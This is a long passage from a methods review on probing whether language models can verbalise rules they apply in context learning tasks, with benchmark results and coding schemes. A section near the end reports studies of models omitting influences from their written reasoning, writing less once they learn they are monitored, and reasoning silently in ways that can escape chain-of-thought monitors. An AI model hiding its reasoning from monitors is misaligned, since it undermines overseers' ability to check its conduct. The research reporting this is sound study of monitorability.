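The best-known evidence that models can apply a pattern without being able to state it comes from *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024). In its basic version, a model is shown five lists of numbers before and after a hidden rule changes them. One such rule replaces each of the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third, so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The model has to state the rule in one question and, in a separate question based on the same examples, predict the result for a new list.

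On three-element lists, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time but transformed the new list correctly 68% of the time. The figures for Claude 3.5 were 44% and 79%. Nearly every other setting showed the same gap, although GPT-4 was slightly better at stating the rule than at transforming lists of eight (46% against 42%).

The models may do better on new cases than on stating rules because a new case is easier to get right by luck. To test this, Li and colleagues altered one of three examples so that it broke the rule. This wouldn't have affected lucky guesses, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66% to 15% on new lists and from 50% to 13% on rules. Claude 3.5's fell from 65% to 22% and from 37% to 7%. The control shows that both kinds of answer depend on the examples, which rules out blind guessing. It doesn't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that predicting is no easier than stating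 the rule, because one task can be easier than another even when both depend on the same evidence.

When GPT-4o stated a rule first and then applied it, its accuracy on new lists fell from 76% to 56% across 200 problems. Its direct answers evidently did not depend on the rule it would have stated.

Li and colleagues argue that models rely on nearby examples instead of the rule. They called an example near if each of its numbers was within 1 of the number in the same position in the test list. With five examples of five-number lists, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time when every example was near, 66% when the examples were random, and 49% when every number in every example differed by more than 1 from the corresponding test number.

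A model that knows the rule should be able to apply it at any distance, so the decline suggests exemplar matching. But exemplar matching can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only copied from similar lists would rarely get all five numbers right when no similar list was available. Near examples may also make the rule easier to find, since they differ from one another by small steps.

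A model that gives the "wrong" rule may have found another one that fits the examples. For instance, [3, 3, 7] becoming [10, 10, 7] fits both adding the first and third numbers and adding the second and third. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) point out in *Beyond Prediction* that earlier studies, including *MIRAGE*, did not control for *identifiability*, which means that the examples shown are enough to single out one rule.

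Liu and colleagues checked identifiability and still found a gap between the models' predictions and their stated rules. Each example had seven or eight attributes, rated low, medium or high, and a label that depended on at most three or four of them. After 100 or 200 examples, four older open models predicted 67% to 83% of new labels correctly, but their stated rules gave the right label for only 50% to 63%, where chance was 50% because the test cases were split evenly between two labels. The models' main mistake in stating the rules was calling nearly every attribute relevant.

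Ambiguous examples therefore can't explain this gap. The result shows that models predict better than they explain, but not that they predict by rule, because they could have reached the correct predictions through similarity to a hundred or more labelled cases. In contrast, *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found that, on tasks with images, models that inferred more accurate rules also answered more accurately. Since this compares different models, it may only mean that stronger models are better at both.

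### Making one rule recoverable

The adventure game of Zheng and colleagues shows how to build identifiability into a task. The game has eight hidden rules, four about which item to buy and four about which extra steps to take. In the clearest one, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role determines the colour:

| Class | Size | Role | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
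| ranger | colossal | prophet | crimson |
| merchant | long | berserker | grey |
| captain | standard | chirurgeon | purple |

There are nine combinations of class and role. The model sees six of them in accounts of earlier adventures, mixed with four accounts that follow no pattern, and has to work out the other three.

Suppose the model saw only that a ranger-prophet required a colossal crimson weapon and a captain-chirurgeon a standard purple one. Class might determine the size, the colour or both. A third account, in which a captain-prophet requires a standard crimson weapon, helps to settle this, because changing only the class from ranger to captain changes only the weapon's size.

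To check a whole set of examples, one can list the three classes in one column and the three roles in another, then draw a line for each combination shown. Zheng and colleagues require the lines to connect all six names into a single network. This takes at least five lines, and the game provides six.

Whether the examples identify a single rule depends on which rules are allowed. A list that assigns a weapon to each combination separately could fit any six examples and still assign any weapon to the other three combinations. The condition guarantees only that no other rule of the same simple form fits.

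This rule also makes copying useless, because the three missing combinations need weapons that never appear in the examples. To pick the right weapon, a model has to combine a size from one account with a colour from another.

### Scoring success and explanation

Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B, Olmo3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-3.1-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, none of them among the strongest models of late 2026. Models can try again after choosing the wrong weapon, so a plain success rate would reward trial and error. The benchmark therefore multiplies the share of goals reached by an efficiency score:

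efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here t is the number of attempts the model took and n is the most attempts that a search through every option could need. For the size-and-colour rule n is 9, so success scores 1 on the first attempt, 0.44 on the second, 0.25 on the third and 0 on the ninth. A model that reached 80% of its goals, always on the second attempt, would score 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.35.

Only the unluckiest search scores zero. A player who tried the nine weapons in random order would average 0.23, because some searches would succeed early. The average is higher with fewer options, reaching 0.42 with three.

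The researchers asked each model to describe the general rule, and Qwen3.5-27B scored each description 2 if it was correct, 1 if it captured part of the structure and 0 if it was wrong. Two people also scored 99 of the descriptions, 33 at each level. Their agreement was 0.795 with each other and 0.84 and 0.79 with Qwen3.5-27B, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen3.5-27B was also one of the six models under test, but its own descriptions received some of the lowest scores, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself. Because the question was about the accounts rather than the model's own play, it tested whether the model could find the rule, not whether it knew how it had chosen.

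The seven human participants averaged 0.64 for success and 0.71 for stating the rule across the eight tasks, with the second score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.51 and 0.41. Zheng and colleagues report these gaps as 13% and 30%, meaning percentage points. People lost some efficiency by mistyping names or walking to the wrong place, mistakes unrelated to understanding the rule.

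On the size-and-colour rule, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than people on success (0.93 against 0.75) but lower on stating the rule (0.60 against 0.79). This is some of the benchmark's best evidence of a gap between applying a rule and stating it, because neither copying nor random search could produce such a high success score. For the models, the correlation between success and explanation was 0.54 overall, but it was 0.72 on the tasks about items and only 0.36 on those about extra steps.

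### Success with no stated rule

The table shows five cases in which a model scored zero for stating the rule. It compares the model's success in the game with the average score of a player who tries the options in random order.

| Model | Rule | Stating it | Success | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | override | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | override | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
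| GPT-5.4-mini | conditional | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | conditional | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | additive steps | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

In the conditional rule, the guardian's class determines whether its role controls the size or the colour of the weapon. In the additive rule, class and role each add to the number of rituals the player must perform. Scores on both rules are close to those expected from random search, so they are weak evidence that the models used a rule they could not state.

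Gemini's 0.60 on the override rule is very close to the score a player would get by copying weapons from the examples and guessing when that failed. Under this rule, class determines the size of the weapon, except that every chirurgeon requires a "great" one. Each game has two test goals, and the examples show each goal's class only with its ordinary weapon. A player who copied the weapon used against another guardian of the same class would succeed at once on one goal but fail at first on the other, where the guardian is a chirurgeon. If this player then tried the remaining three sizes at random, the average score would be 0.57.

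Such a player might honestly report that class determines the weapon. The judge's instructions for the tasks about extra steps give a similar sentence, "Each entity needs a specific weapon based on its class", as an example of an answer that scores 0. If the judge was as strict about the override rule, it would have given no credit for an accurate report of a cruder rule, which is the problem that Shanks and St. John's information criterion is meant to prevent.

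### Changing how much the examples reveal

Zheng and colleagues also varied how many examples GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B saw: none, a third of the number needed to identify the rule, two thirds, the full number, or double it. On four of the eight tasks, including the size-and-colour rule, success rose until the models had enough examples and then levelled off. If the models had only benefited from more text, doubling the examples should have raised success further.

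With the conditional rule, by contrast, success peaked while the examples were still incomplete, and then declined. The researchers explain this using a baseline they call *contextual bias*, which is the chance of being right when picking at random among the different answers in the examples. If two weapons have appeared and one of them is correct, that chance is one in two, but with six weapons it is one in six. More examples can therefore make copying less successful even as they make the rule clearer. The models' scores followed this baseline, which suggests that the models were copying.

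A model can score low in the game even if it has learned the rule. When the researchers asked directly which item or step a guardian required, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 0.10 higher than its game score on the item tasks and 0.27 higher on the step tasks. A task that tests whether a model has learned a rule should therefore be as simple as possible to carry out.

### A checklist for the behavioural half

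- Use invented words and endings, and check that the model doesn't recognise the material.
- Before running anything, write down what resemblance, copying and the likeliest alternative rules predict for each test item. Include enough items on which they disagree with the intended rule.
- Check that the examples leave only one rule of the intended kind.
- Make sure that the regular answer is not also the most frequent one, or use test items whose full answers never appear in the examples.
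- Work out what copying and trial and error would score under the same scoring method.
- Repeat the task with too few examples to determine the rule. Performance should fall.
- Keep the model's first answer to every item, because an average can hide a cruder rule that the model followed consistently.

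## Asking the model what it did: wording, format and timing

Once experimenters have evidence that a model applies a rule, they can ask the model about it. The wording of the question, the form of the answer and when the question is asked can all change the result. Ma and Xu asked the same two models different questions in each of their three experiments, and how much a model seemed to know depended partly on how they asked.

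| Format | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "How did you choose your answers?" | Gives no hint of what the rule is | Misses partial knowledge |
| Follow-up | "What else did you notice about the endings?" | Brings out details missing from a short first answer | Suggests that there was something to notice |
| Multiple choice | "Which ending was regular: -ka, -po, -lee or none?" | Easy to score, with a known guessing rate | Shows the model the right answer |
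| Correction | "This sentence is wrong. How would you fix it?" | Tests knowledge without asking for grammatical terms | The model can copy a correct example |
| Item-by-item questionnaire | "Which letter usually comes first?" | Detects fragments of a rule | Tells the model where to look |

The narrower formats come closer to meeting Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion because they give the model more cues. But those cues may also give the model information it didn't use during the task. It makes sense to ask the open question first, because once the model has seen the options, a correct answer no longer shows that it would have named the rule unaided.

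Multiple-choice questions can also lead reasoning models to work backwards from the options, looking for a way to justify one. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) found that this often happened when such models answered questions about what other people think. It happened less when the models had to reason first and match their conclusion to an option afterwards. A probe can impose the same order by collecting an open answer before showing any options.

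### Describing a grammar and correcting its errors

Ma and Xu's second experiment used a small artificial language that Virginia Valian and Seana Coulson devised in 1988. Every sentence has two phrases, each made up of a marker word followed by a content word. In one version, the marker "alt" goes with six content words, including "deech" and "tasp", and the marker "erd" goes with six others, including "hift" and "ghope". The phrases can come in either order, so "alt deech erd hift" and "erd hift alt deech" are both correct.

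The models read 24 correct sentences and then judged 96 more in four rounds, without feedback. Half of the 96 were correct, and the rest contained four kinds of error in equal numbers:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A marker comes after its content word | alt deech hift erd |
| A content word replaces a marker | hift ghope alt deech |
| One content word has the wrong marker | alt hift erd ghope |
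| Both content words have the wrong marker | alt hift erd deech |

Valian and Coulson's human participants learned the word order and the two word classes almost at once, and accepted fewer than 1% of sentences that violated them. They took longer to learn which marker goes with which content words. When the language had two markers, people accepted 88% of the sentences with wrong pairings in the first round and 27% in the last. When it had four markers, each occurring half as often, they still accepted 62% in the last round.

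Neither o3-mini nor GPT-4o improved over the four rounds, and neither accepted any incorrect sentences. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences, but o3-mini rejected nearly all of them, so it did little better than a program that always answers "incorrect".

Ma and Xu then asked the models how they had judged the sentences and what patterns they had observed. Finally, they showed the models faulty sentences of all four kinds, said that each was incorrect, and asked why and how to fix it.

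In every run, gpt-4o distinguished markers from content words and described part of the word order, though in some runs it allowed the two phrases in only one order. It never worked out which marker goes with which content words, and it could correct only the errors of order and word class.

Ma and Xu write that these answers mirror the model's judgments, but the judgments suggest that it had learned more than it reported. A model relying only on the order and the word classes would have accepted wrongly paired sentences as often as correct ones, or about 14 of the 24 in each run. gpt-4o accepted no wrongly paired sentences. Its judgments therefore depended on information about the pairings that it could not report, which is stronger evidence of a gap between judgment and report than the plural experiment provides.

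That information could have been a memory of word pairs rather than a rule. The language has only twelve permitted pairs of marker and content word, and each appears four times on average in the 24 training sentences, while a wrong pair such as "alt hift" never appears. A model could reject every wrongly paired sentence by checking whether it had seen each pair of neighbouring words before, much as Perruchet and Pacteau's students could judge letter strings from letter pairs. An open question about patterns is unlikely to bring out this kind of knowledge.

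In many runs, o3-mini answered that it had found no general rules and had compared each sentence with the examples. In one run, it wrote that "a 'correct' sentence must match one of the examples". This fits the model's behaviour well. The language allows 72 correct sentences. The model had read 24 of them, and the test contained 48 correct ones. If these were the other 48, a model looking for exact matches would have rejected them all.

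In another run, the model instead attributed its answers to "an overall impression rather than an explicit, rule-based system". In Dienes and Scott's scheme, the first answer would count as memory and the second as intuition. Only the first could be used to predict which sentences the model would reject. Even so, the model could have inferred that answer from its own long list of rejections, so it may not describe how the model worked.

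Although o3-mini said it had no rule, it corrected almost all the faulty sentences, including the wrongly paired ones. Ma and Xu found that it did this by referring to particular training sentences. Every training sentence is correct, so a model can pass this test by copying one.

A stricter version would let the model change only one word and require the result to be a sentence not among the examples. For "alt hift erd ghope", the model would have to replace "hift" with one of the six words that go with "alt". Guessing would still often succeed, because six of the eleven other content words are right. The test therefore needs several sentences for each kind of error.

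On the open description, gpt-4o did better because it at least identified the word classes, but o3-mini did better on the corrections. If an experimenter had used only one format, their conclusion about which model understood the language could have depended on which format they chose.

### Seven questions about letters

In their third experiment, Ma and Xu used the two finite-state grammars of Alamia and colleagues. The models judged 120 strings, half of them with one wrong letter, and received feedback after every answer. Both models became more accurate as they went on, and both did better on the simpler grammar, as people had. Ma and Xu then asked the models seven questions from the human experiment, such as which letters are more likely to come first, which cannot occur twice in a row, and which are more likely to follow "XT".

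The human results show that narrow questions can reveal knowledge that an open question misses. All 30 participants showed no knowledge of the grammar in their answers to the open question. But on the seven narrow questions, those who had learned the simpler grammar picked out more of the right letters than those who had learned the harder one. They were no more confident, which suggests that they didn't realise they knew more.

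Alamia and colleagues scored these answers in two ways. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct letters a person ticks, and *specificity* is the share of incorrect letters the person leaves blank. Both are needed because someone who ticks every letter has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Only sensitivity differed between the grammars.

The models also answered more of the questions correctly for the simpler grammar. Guessing may explain part of the difference, since that grammar uses four letters and the other uses five. The models' scores are not directly comparable with people's, because people chose from printed letters and the models wrote free answers.

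Narrow questions don't always reveal more than open ones. Alamia and colleagues also tested 26 people on two grammars in which the second half of a string depends on the first. Each letter is paired with another, such as P with T and N with H. After PPN, one grammar gives the paired letters in reverse order (HTT) and the other gives them in the same order (TTH).

Afterwards the participants had to find the wrong letters in seven faulty strings and then say what rule they had followed. Six people could do both. The other 20 could do neither, although their judgments during the task had also risen above chance. These rules connect letters that may be far apart, so knowing which letters tend to be neighbours would help little in finding the errors.

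Alamia and colleagues present the seven questions as a test of explicit knowledge, whereas Ma and Xu call them a test of implicit knowledge. A model that answers "M" has put something about the strings into words, so its answer is verbalised knowledge, though of a fragment rather than a rule. When people answer the questions, the objection that Reber's side raised against cued tests also applies.

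A language model's score may measure only how well the model can count first letters in the labelled strings still in its prompt.

Alamia and colleagues also used a control that would be easy to adapt to language models. After the questionnaire, they showed people a diagram of the grammar and had them classify 20 more strings. Performance changed clearly on both grammars, which suggests that people had not been using the complete rules before. The experimenter can give a model the rule in the prompt. If accuracy rises, the model was not already applying the full rule. If accuracy stays low, the model cannot carry out the rule even when given it, and the task is too hard for a probe.

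### Questions that presuppose a pattern

Ma and Xu's second closing question, "Can you tell me more about the patterns you observed?", implies that there were patterns and that the model observed them. A cooperative model will describe one whether or not it noticed anything during the task. The letter questions have the same fault on a smaller scale, because asking which letter cannot occur twice in a row implies that there is such a letter.

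To measure how often such a question produces a false report, an experimenter needs control runs with no rule to find, which Ma and Xu did not include. In the plural task, these runs would use the same nouns and paragraphs but assign the five endings to the 49 plurals at random, regardless of the noun. Each ending should appear nine or ten times, so that none is the most frequent by chance.

Even then, plurals have an ending and singulars do not, so a model that reports this pattern is right. The coder should therefore count only claims that one particular ending is regular, or the experimenter should put random endings on the singular nouns as well.

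The control runs make it possible to correct the results. Suppose that a share *k* of runs really know of a pattern and always report it, while the others report one at the same rate *f* as the control runs. The share of runs that report a pattern is then

h = k + (1 − k)f, so k = (h − f) / (1 − f)

In the condition with four exceptions, 6 of gpt-4o's 15 runs reported a pattern, so *h* is 0.40. If 20% of control runs also reported one, *k* would be 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If 40% did, *k* would be zero, and the six reports would be no evidence of knowledge. The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, so it gives only a rough estimate.

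Fifteen control runs are too few to show that false reports are rare. Even if none of them produced a false report, the true rate could be as high as 18% (the 95% upper limit). Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 independent runs without a false report.

Leading questions distort the naming code less. A model that invents a regular ending has five to choose from, so if 40% of control runs named an ending and chose evenly, only 8% would name -ka. The wording is therefore unlikely to explain the ten o3-mini runs that named -ka, though it could explain gpt-4o's six vague reports of a pattern.

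A more neutral question would be "Did the endings follow any pattern, or did they seem arbitrary?" This makes it as easy to report no pattern as to report one. It may not remove the bias completely, because it still draws attention to the endings, so the control runs remain necessary.

### The same conversation, a copy or a fresh one

In-context learning does not change the model's weights, so an experimenter can copy the conversation after the last test item and ask a different question in each copy, which is impossible with a human participant. Every copy contains the same examples and answers, so differences between the replies come from the questions or from randomness in the model's output. The experimenter can measure that randomness by asking the same question in several copies.

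In the marker-word experiment, gpt-4o described the grammar and left out the pairings before it had to correct sentences in the same conversation. It may have failed to correct the pairings partly because it was following its own incomplete description. Asking for the corrections in a copy of the conversation without that description would test this.

Asking a learner questions during the task encourages them to look for a pattern. Copies also solve this problem. The experimenter can copy the conversation after the third item, ask the copy how it is choosing, and continue the task with the original. The original never receives the question, so the question can't affect its later answers.

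If the experimenter starts a fresh conversation, gives the model the same examples without the test items or answers, and asks for the rule, the reply shows what the model can work out from the examples alone. If that reply is as good as the one in the original conversation, the original reply is no evidence that the model reported on its own earlier processing. A fresh conversation without the examples makes sense only for rules that the model learned during training.

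The experimenter should also avoid announcing the probe in advance. Ma and Xu announced it in their first two experiments, and in the second they also told the model after each test round to take some time to reflect. Such messages may encourage a model to look for a rule it would otherwise have ignored. One can measure this effect by leaving the messages out of half the runs and comparing the test answers.

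### How asking for reasons changes performance

People sometimes do worse if they have to explain before they answer. In one experiment, participants judged whether two statements were consistent. Those who first had to explain how two inconsistent statements could both be true made worse judgments than those who explained afterwards. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on the task from this study and on tasks from five others in which deliberation harms people's performance. It compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning, known as *chain of thought*.

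In one task, artificial grammar learning, the models saw 15 strings from a finite-state grammar and had to decide whether a new string belonged to it. Liu and colleagues made each ungrammatical string by replacing one letter in a grammatical one. The task had 4,400 problems across 100 grammars, and chance accuracy was 50%.

| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
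| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

GPT-4o lost 23 points, more than half of its advantage over guessing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nothing. Liu and colleagues also report a 36-point drop for the early reasoning model o1-preview, but they compare its 57.7% with GPT-4o's direct score of 94.0%, so part of the difference may come from using two different models.

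A second task is closer to the plural language because it has a rule with exceptions. The models had to learn labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The models went through the list repeatedly, with feedback, until they got every label right or had made 15 passes.

GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned before each answer. With reasoning, it often failed to finish. It stayed at about eight correct labels out of ten, which is what the general rule would give, even though the correct answers for the other two were already in the conversation. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 passes to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5.

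Reasoning seems to have led the models to look for a simple rule and stick to it. When the prompt strongly directed them to match licence plates, reasoning no longer did any harm. By the same logic, a model that has to explain each plural as it goes might start putting -ka on every noun, in which case the probe would create the regular behaviour it was meant to investigate.

Those results describe models from 2024, and later results are mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks that depend on individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. It compared the same model with reasoning on and off, which is a fairer comparison. Reasoning hurt Qwen3.6-27B's performance when it had one example, and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks where it already scored close to the maximum. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored above 99% on two tasks.

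*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that longer reasoning helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some others, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then declines.

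Ma and Xu's third experiment is the closest of these to the original grammar test. In it, gpt-4o was more accurate than the reasoning model o3-mini. The Bayes factor was 4.63, so the results were 4.63 times as likely if the models differed in accuracy as if they did not, which is moderate evidence. But these are again two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the difference.

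The effect of reasoning evidently depends on the task and the model, so an experimenter can't infer it from earlier work. The practical solution is to run the task with and without reasoning and compare the regularisation rates before interpreting any explanation.

### Reasoning as a report made during the task

A model's written reasoning is also a kind of report, produced before the answer rather than after the task. Whether reading it can replace a post-task probe depends on what one wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates *influence*, which is why a model gave an answer, from *process*, which is the steps it took to get there. Reasoning that lists the plurals of "mawg" and "tomber" before choosing "sepka" reports a process, but it may omit an influence, such as the model's previous answer, which also ended in -ka.

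In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions to test whether models report what influenced their answers. When models used a hint, the rate at which their written reasoning mentioned it was often below 20%. Nisbett and Wilson's students had similarly failed to mention the word pairs that influenced their answers. In both studies the experimenters knew about the influence because they had planted it, which is the most reliable way to check such a report.

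Written reasoning is still useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading it may detect misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at actions and outputs alone, but warns that changes in training could make the reasoning less informative.

By December 2026 there were signs that this was happening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. Their evidence came from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of models not yet released.

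One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

Working out a plural ending from 13 paragraphs is much easier than that, so an experimenter can no longer assume that a model that answers immediately has not worked out the rule first. Switching off written reasoning was a reasonable way to prevent deliberate rule-finding in the models of 2024, but in current models it may only hide it from the experimenter.

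The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The result does not show how often models leave things out without being told to.

Models may also write differently when the context indicates that someone is reading. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored, and in one test Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. So the instructions for a probe should not mention that anyone will examine the reasoning.

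If the provider makes the model's reasoning available, the experimenter should save it and code it separately from the closing answers. If the model compares each new noun with "mawg" or "daygin" in its reasoning, but then says in its closing answer that it used a general rule, the two reports conflict, and the test answers can help show which is closer to what the model did.

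## Coding the answers

The answer to a post-task probe is a few sentences of free text, which someone has to score. The same answer can pass under one coding scheme and fail under another, so the choice of scheme partly determines how much a model seems to know.

### Four schemes and four sample answers

Ma and Xu use the simplest scheme, with separate codes for recognition and naming. This let them show that gpt-4o sometimes reported a pattern but never correctly named -ka. Neither code records whether the model said when the ending applies.

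Zheng and colleagues score answers from 0 to 2, giving 1 to a partly correct answer and ignoring wording. An answer can include examples, but it loses marks if it lists them without giving the general rule. The scale's weak point is that a score of 1 covers very different kinds of partial knowledge.

The third scheme has three classes and comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a study of grid puzzles by Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues. A rule is *correct and intended* if it fits the examples and matches the idea the designers intended, *correct but unintended* if it fits the examples in some other way, and *incorrect* if it doesn't fit them.

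Research on second-language learning offers a fourth scheme, which separates noticing a form from understanding its rule. Richard Schmidt, who drew this distinction, argued that learners have to notice a form to learn it but may not need to understand the rule behind it. For example, someone who registers that "mawgka" ended in -ka has noticed the form, while someone who knows that -ka makes nouns plural, with a few exceptions, has understood the rule.

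None of the four answers below comes from a real model. They refer to the version of the plural language in which five nouns take -ka and four have endings of their own.

| Invented answer | Recognition | Naming | 0 to 2 | Three classes | Noticing or understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I followed the patterns in the paragraphs." | Yes | No | 0 | Unclear | Neither |
| "The regular endings were -ka and -po." | Yes | No | 1 | Incorrect | Noticing |
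| "Common nouns take -ka, and each rare noun has its own ending." | Yes | Yes | 1 | Correct but unintended | Noticing |
| "Mawg became mawgka, so I wrote sepka." | No | No | 0 | Unclear | Noticing |

An answer such as "Add -ka, except to four nouns with endings of their own" would get the top mark in every column.

The first answer counts as recognition, although a model could write it without having read the paragraphs. The last answer applies the right ending to a new noun, but a coder who read Ma and Xu's two codes strictly would give it neither. A study that reported only the recognition code would wrongly rank the first answer above the last.

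The third answer fits all nine nouns, because the five that take -ka are also the most frequent. But its prediction differs from the intended rule's for new nouns, which count as rare because the model has never seen them in the plural. The naming code cannot distinguish the two rules.

Coders can record four things about each answer separately: whether it states that there is a regularity, which endings it lists as regular, the conditions it gives for using them, and whether the resulting rule fits every example. They can then use these entries to score the answer under all four schemes, without committing to one. A reader who would give credit for "-ka and -po" can recalculate the results without rereading the answers.

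### Noticing without understanding

Yang (2024), in *The Role of Implicit Learning in L2 Morphosyntax*, taught 40 Chinese speakers of English four invented articles. Yang told them that "gi" and "ul" go before animals and that "ro" and "ne" go before people. Yang did not tell them a second rule, which was that "gi" is for predators, "ul" for prey, "ro" for powerful people and "ne" for powerless people.

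After studying 20 phrases such as "gi tiger", the participants chose an article for each of 40 new nouns. Both articles fitted the rule the participants knew, so they could score above 50% only by learning something related to the hidden rule. Yang then asked whether they had found a hidden rule, and counted any mention of predators and prey, or of power, as awareness.

By this standard, 9 people were aware of the rule and 31 were not. The aware group chose correctly 76.4% of the time. The unaware group chose correctly 54.7% of the time, which is slightly but significantly above chance (p = 0.034), and Yang concludes that this group had learned the rule implicitly.

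Two participants show how much the results depend on the coding. One said they could not give a rule but strongly felt that one existed and that "gi" and "ul" might go with different kinds of animals. Yang coded this person as unaware, but they got 95% of the answers right. Another, coded as aware, described the rule about power but swapped the two articles, and scored 47.5%.

The published mean and standard deviation are enough to repeat the significance test without the person who scored 95%. The other 30 unaware participants average 53.3%, and p rises to about 0.057. The main evidence for implicit learning is therefore significant at the usual 0.05 level only because that person was coded as unaware.

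A code with three levels (no relevant report, noticing, understanding) would have suited the first case better, because this person had noticed a relevant distinction without working out what it was. Another participant suspected that the articles had to do with "positive and negative things". Yang coded this answer as unaware, but a rule like that might pick the right article for many nouns, including "king" and "refugee". The answer could therefore count as reportable knowledge of a cruder rule under Shanks and St. John's information criterion.

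Yang suggests that Dienes and Scott's options could separate the two levels, with "rules" indicating understanding and "intuition" or "memory" indicating noticing. However, most participants ticked more than one option, and some in the unaware group ticked "rules", so a coder still has to read their written answers.

Whether people report awareness can also depend on when they are asked. Yang describes an earlier experiment by Hama and Leow in which people thought aloud during a similar task. Two of the eight who showed awareness while thinking aloud did not report it afterwards, and one person reported awareness only afterwards. Rebuschat concluded from six experiments that final reports help show what learners noticed but are not sensitive enough to show whether they were aware of what they had learned. A coder should therefore label a negative answer "no rule reported" rather than "unaware".

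### A rule that fits for the wrong reason

Beger and colleagues show what the class of correct but unintended rules can add, in a study first released in October 2025 and since revised. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles based on 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

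OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a rule and a finished grid in the same reply. The requested format put the rule first, so this was not strictly a post-task probe, but the answers raise the same coding problems.

In one puzzle, Claude gave the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number representing each colour, and removing the first two. The coders classed this rule as correct but unintended because it worked on all the examples, although it gave a wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples.

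One member of the team classified each rule by comparing it with the designers' rule, a second reviewed the decision, and the team discussed any disagreements. To test reliability, four coders independently classified 192 rules from 48 puzzles, with one rule per puzzle from each model and one from a person. Pairs of coders agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Their mean Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.70.

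The next table gives the main comparison. The models received each grid as rows of numbers and could run Python code, while people saw pictures. The last four columns show the kinds of rules given with correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
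| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. Scoring only the grids would have made o3 look slightly better than people at this kind of reasoning.

The human figure is uncertain because it comes from an earlier experiment that kept people's rules only when their grids were correct, and the coders could not classify almost 19% of those rules. Leaving out the unclassified rules raises the figure to 8.9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26.1%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the size of the gap depends on what those rules were. The different formats may also have contributed to the gap, because a solver can use a shortcut such as Gemini's tie-break only if it is given the colours as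 numbers.

When the models received the puzzles as images, they found the right rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 gave the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles and a correct grid on 29.2%. The figures were 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude, and 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of them but stated the intended rule for about 57%. Accuracy therefore overstated its grasp of the intended rules, whereas with images accuracy had understated it.

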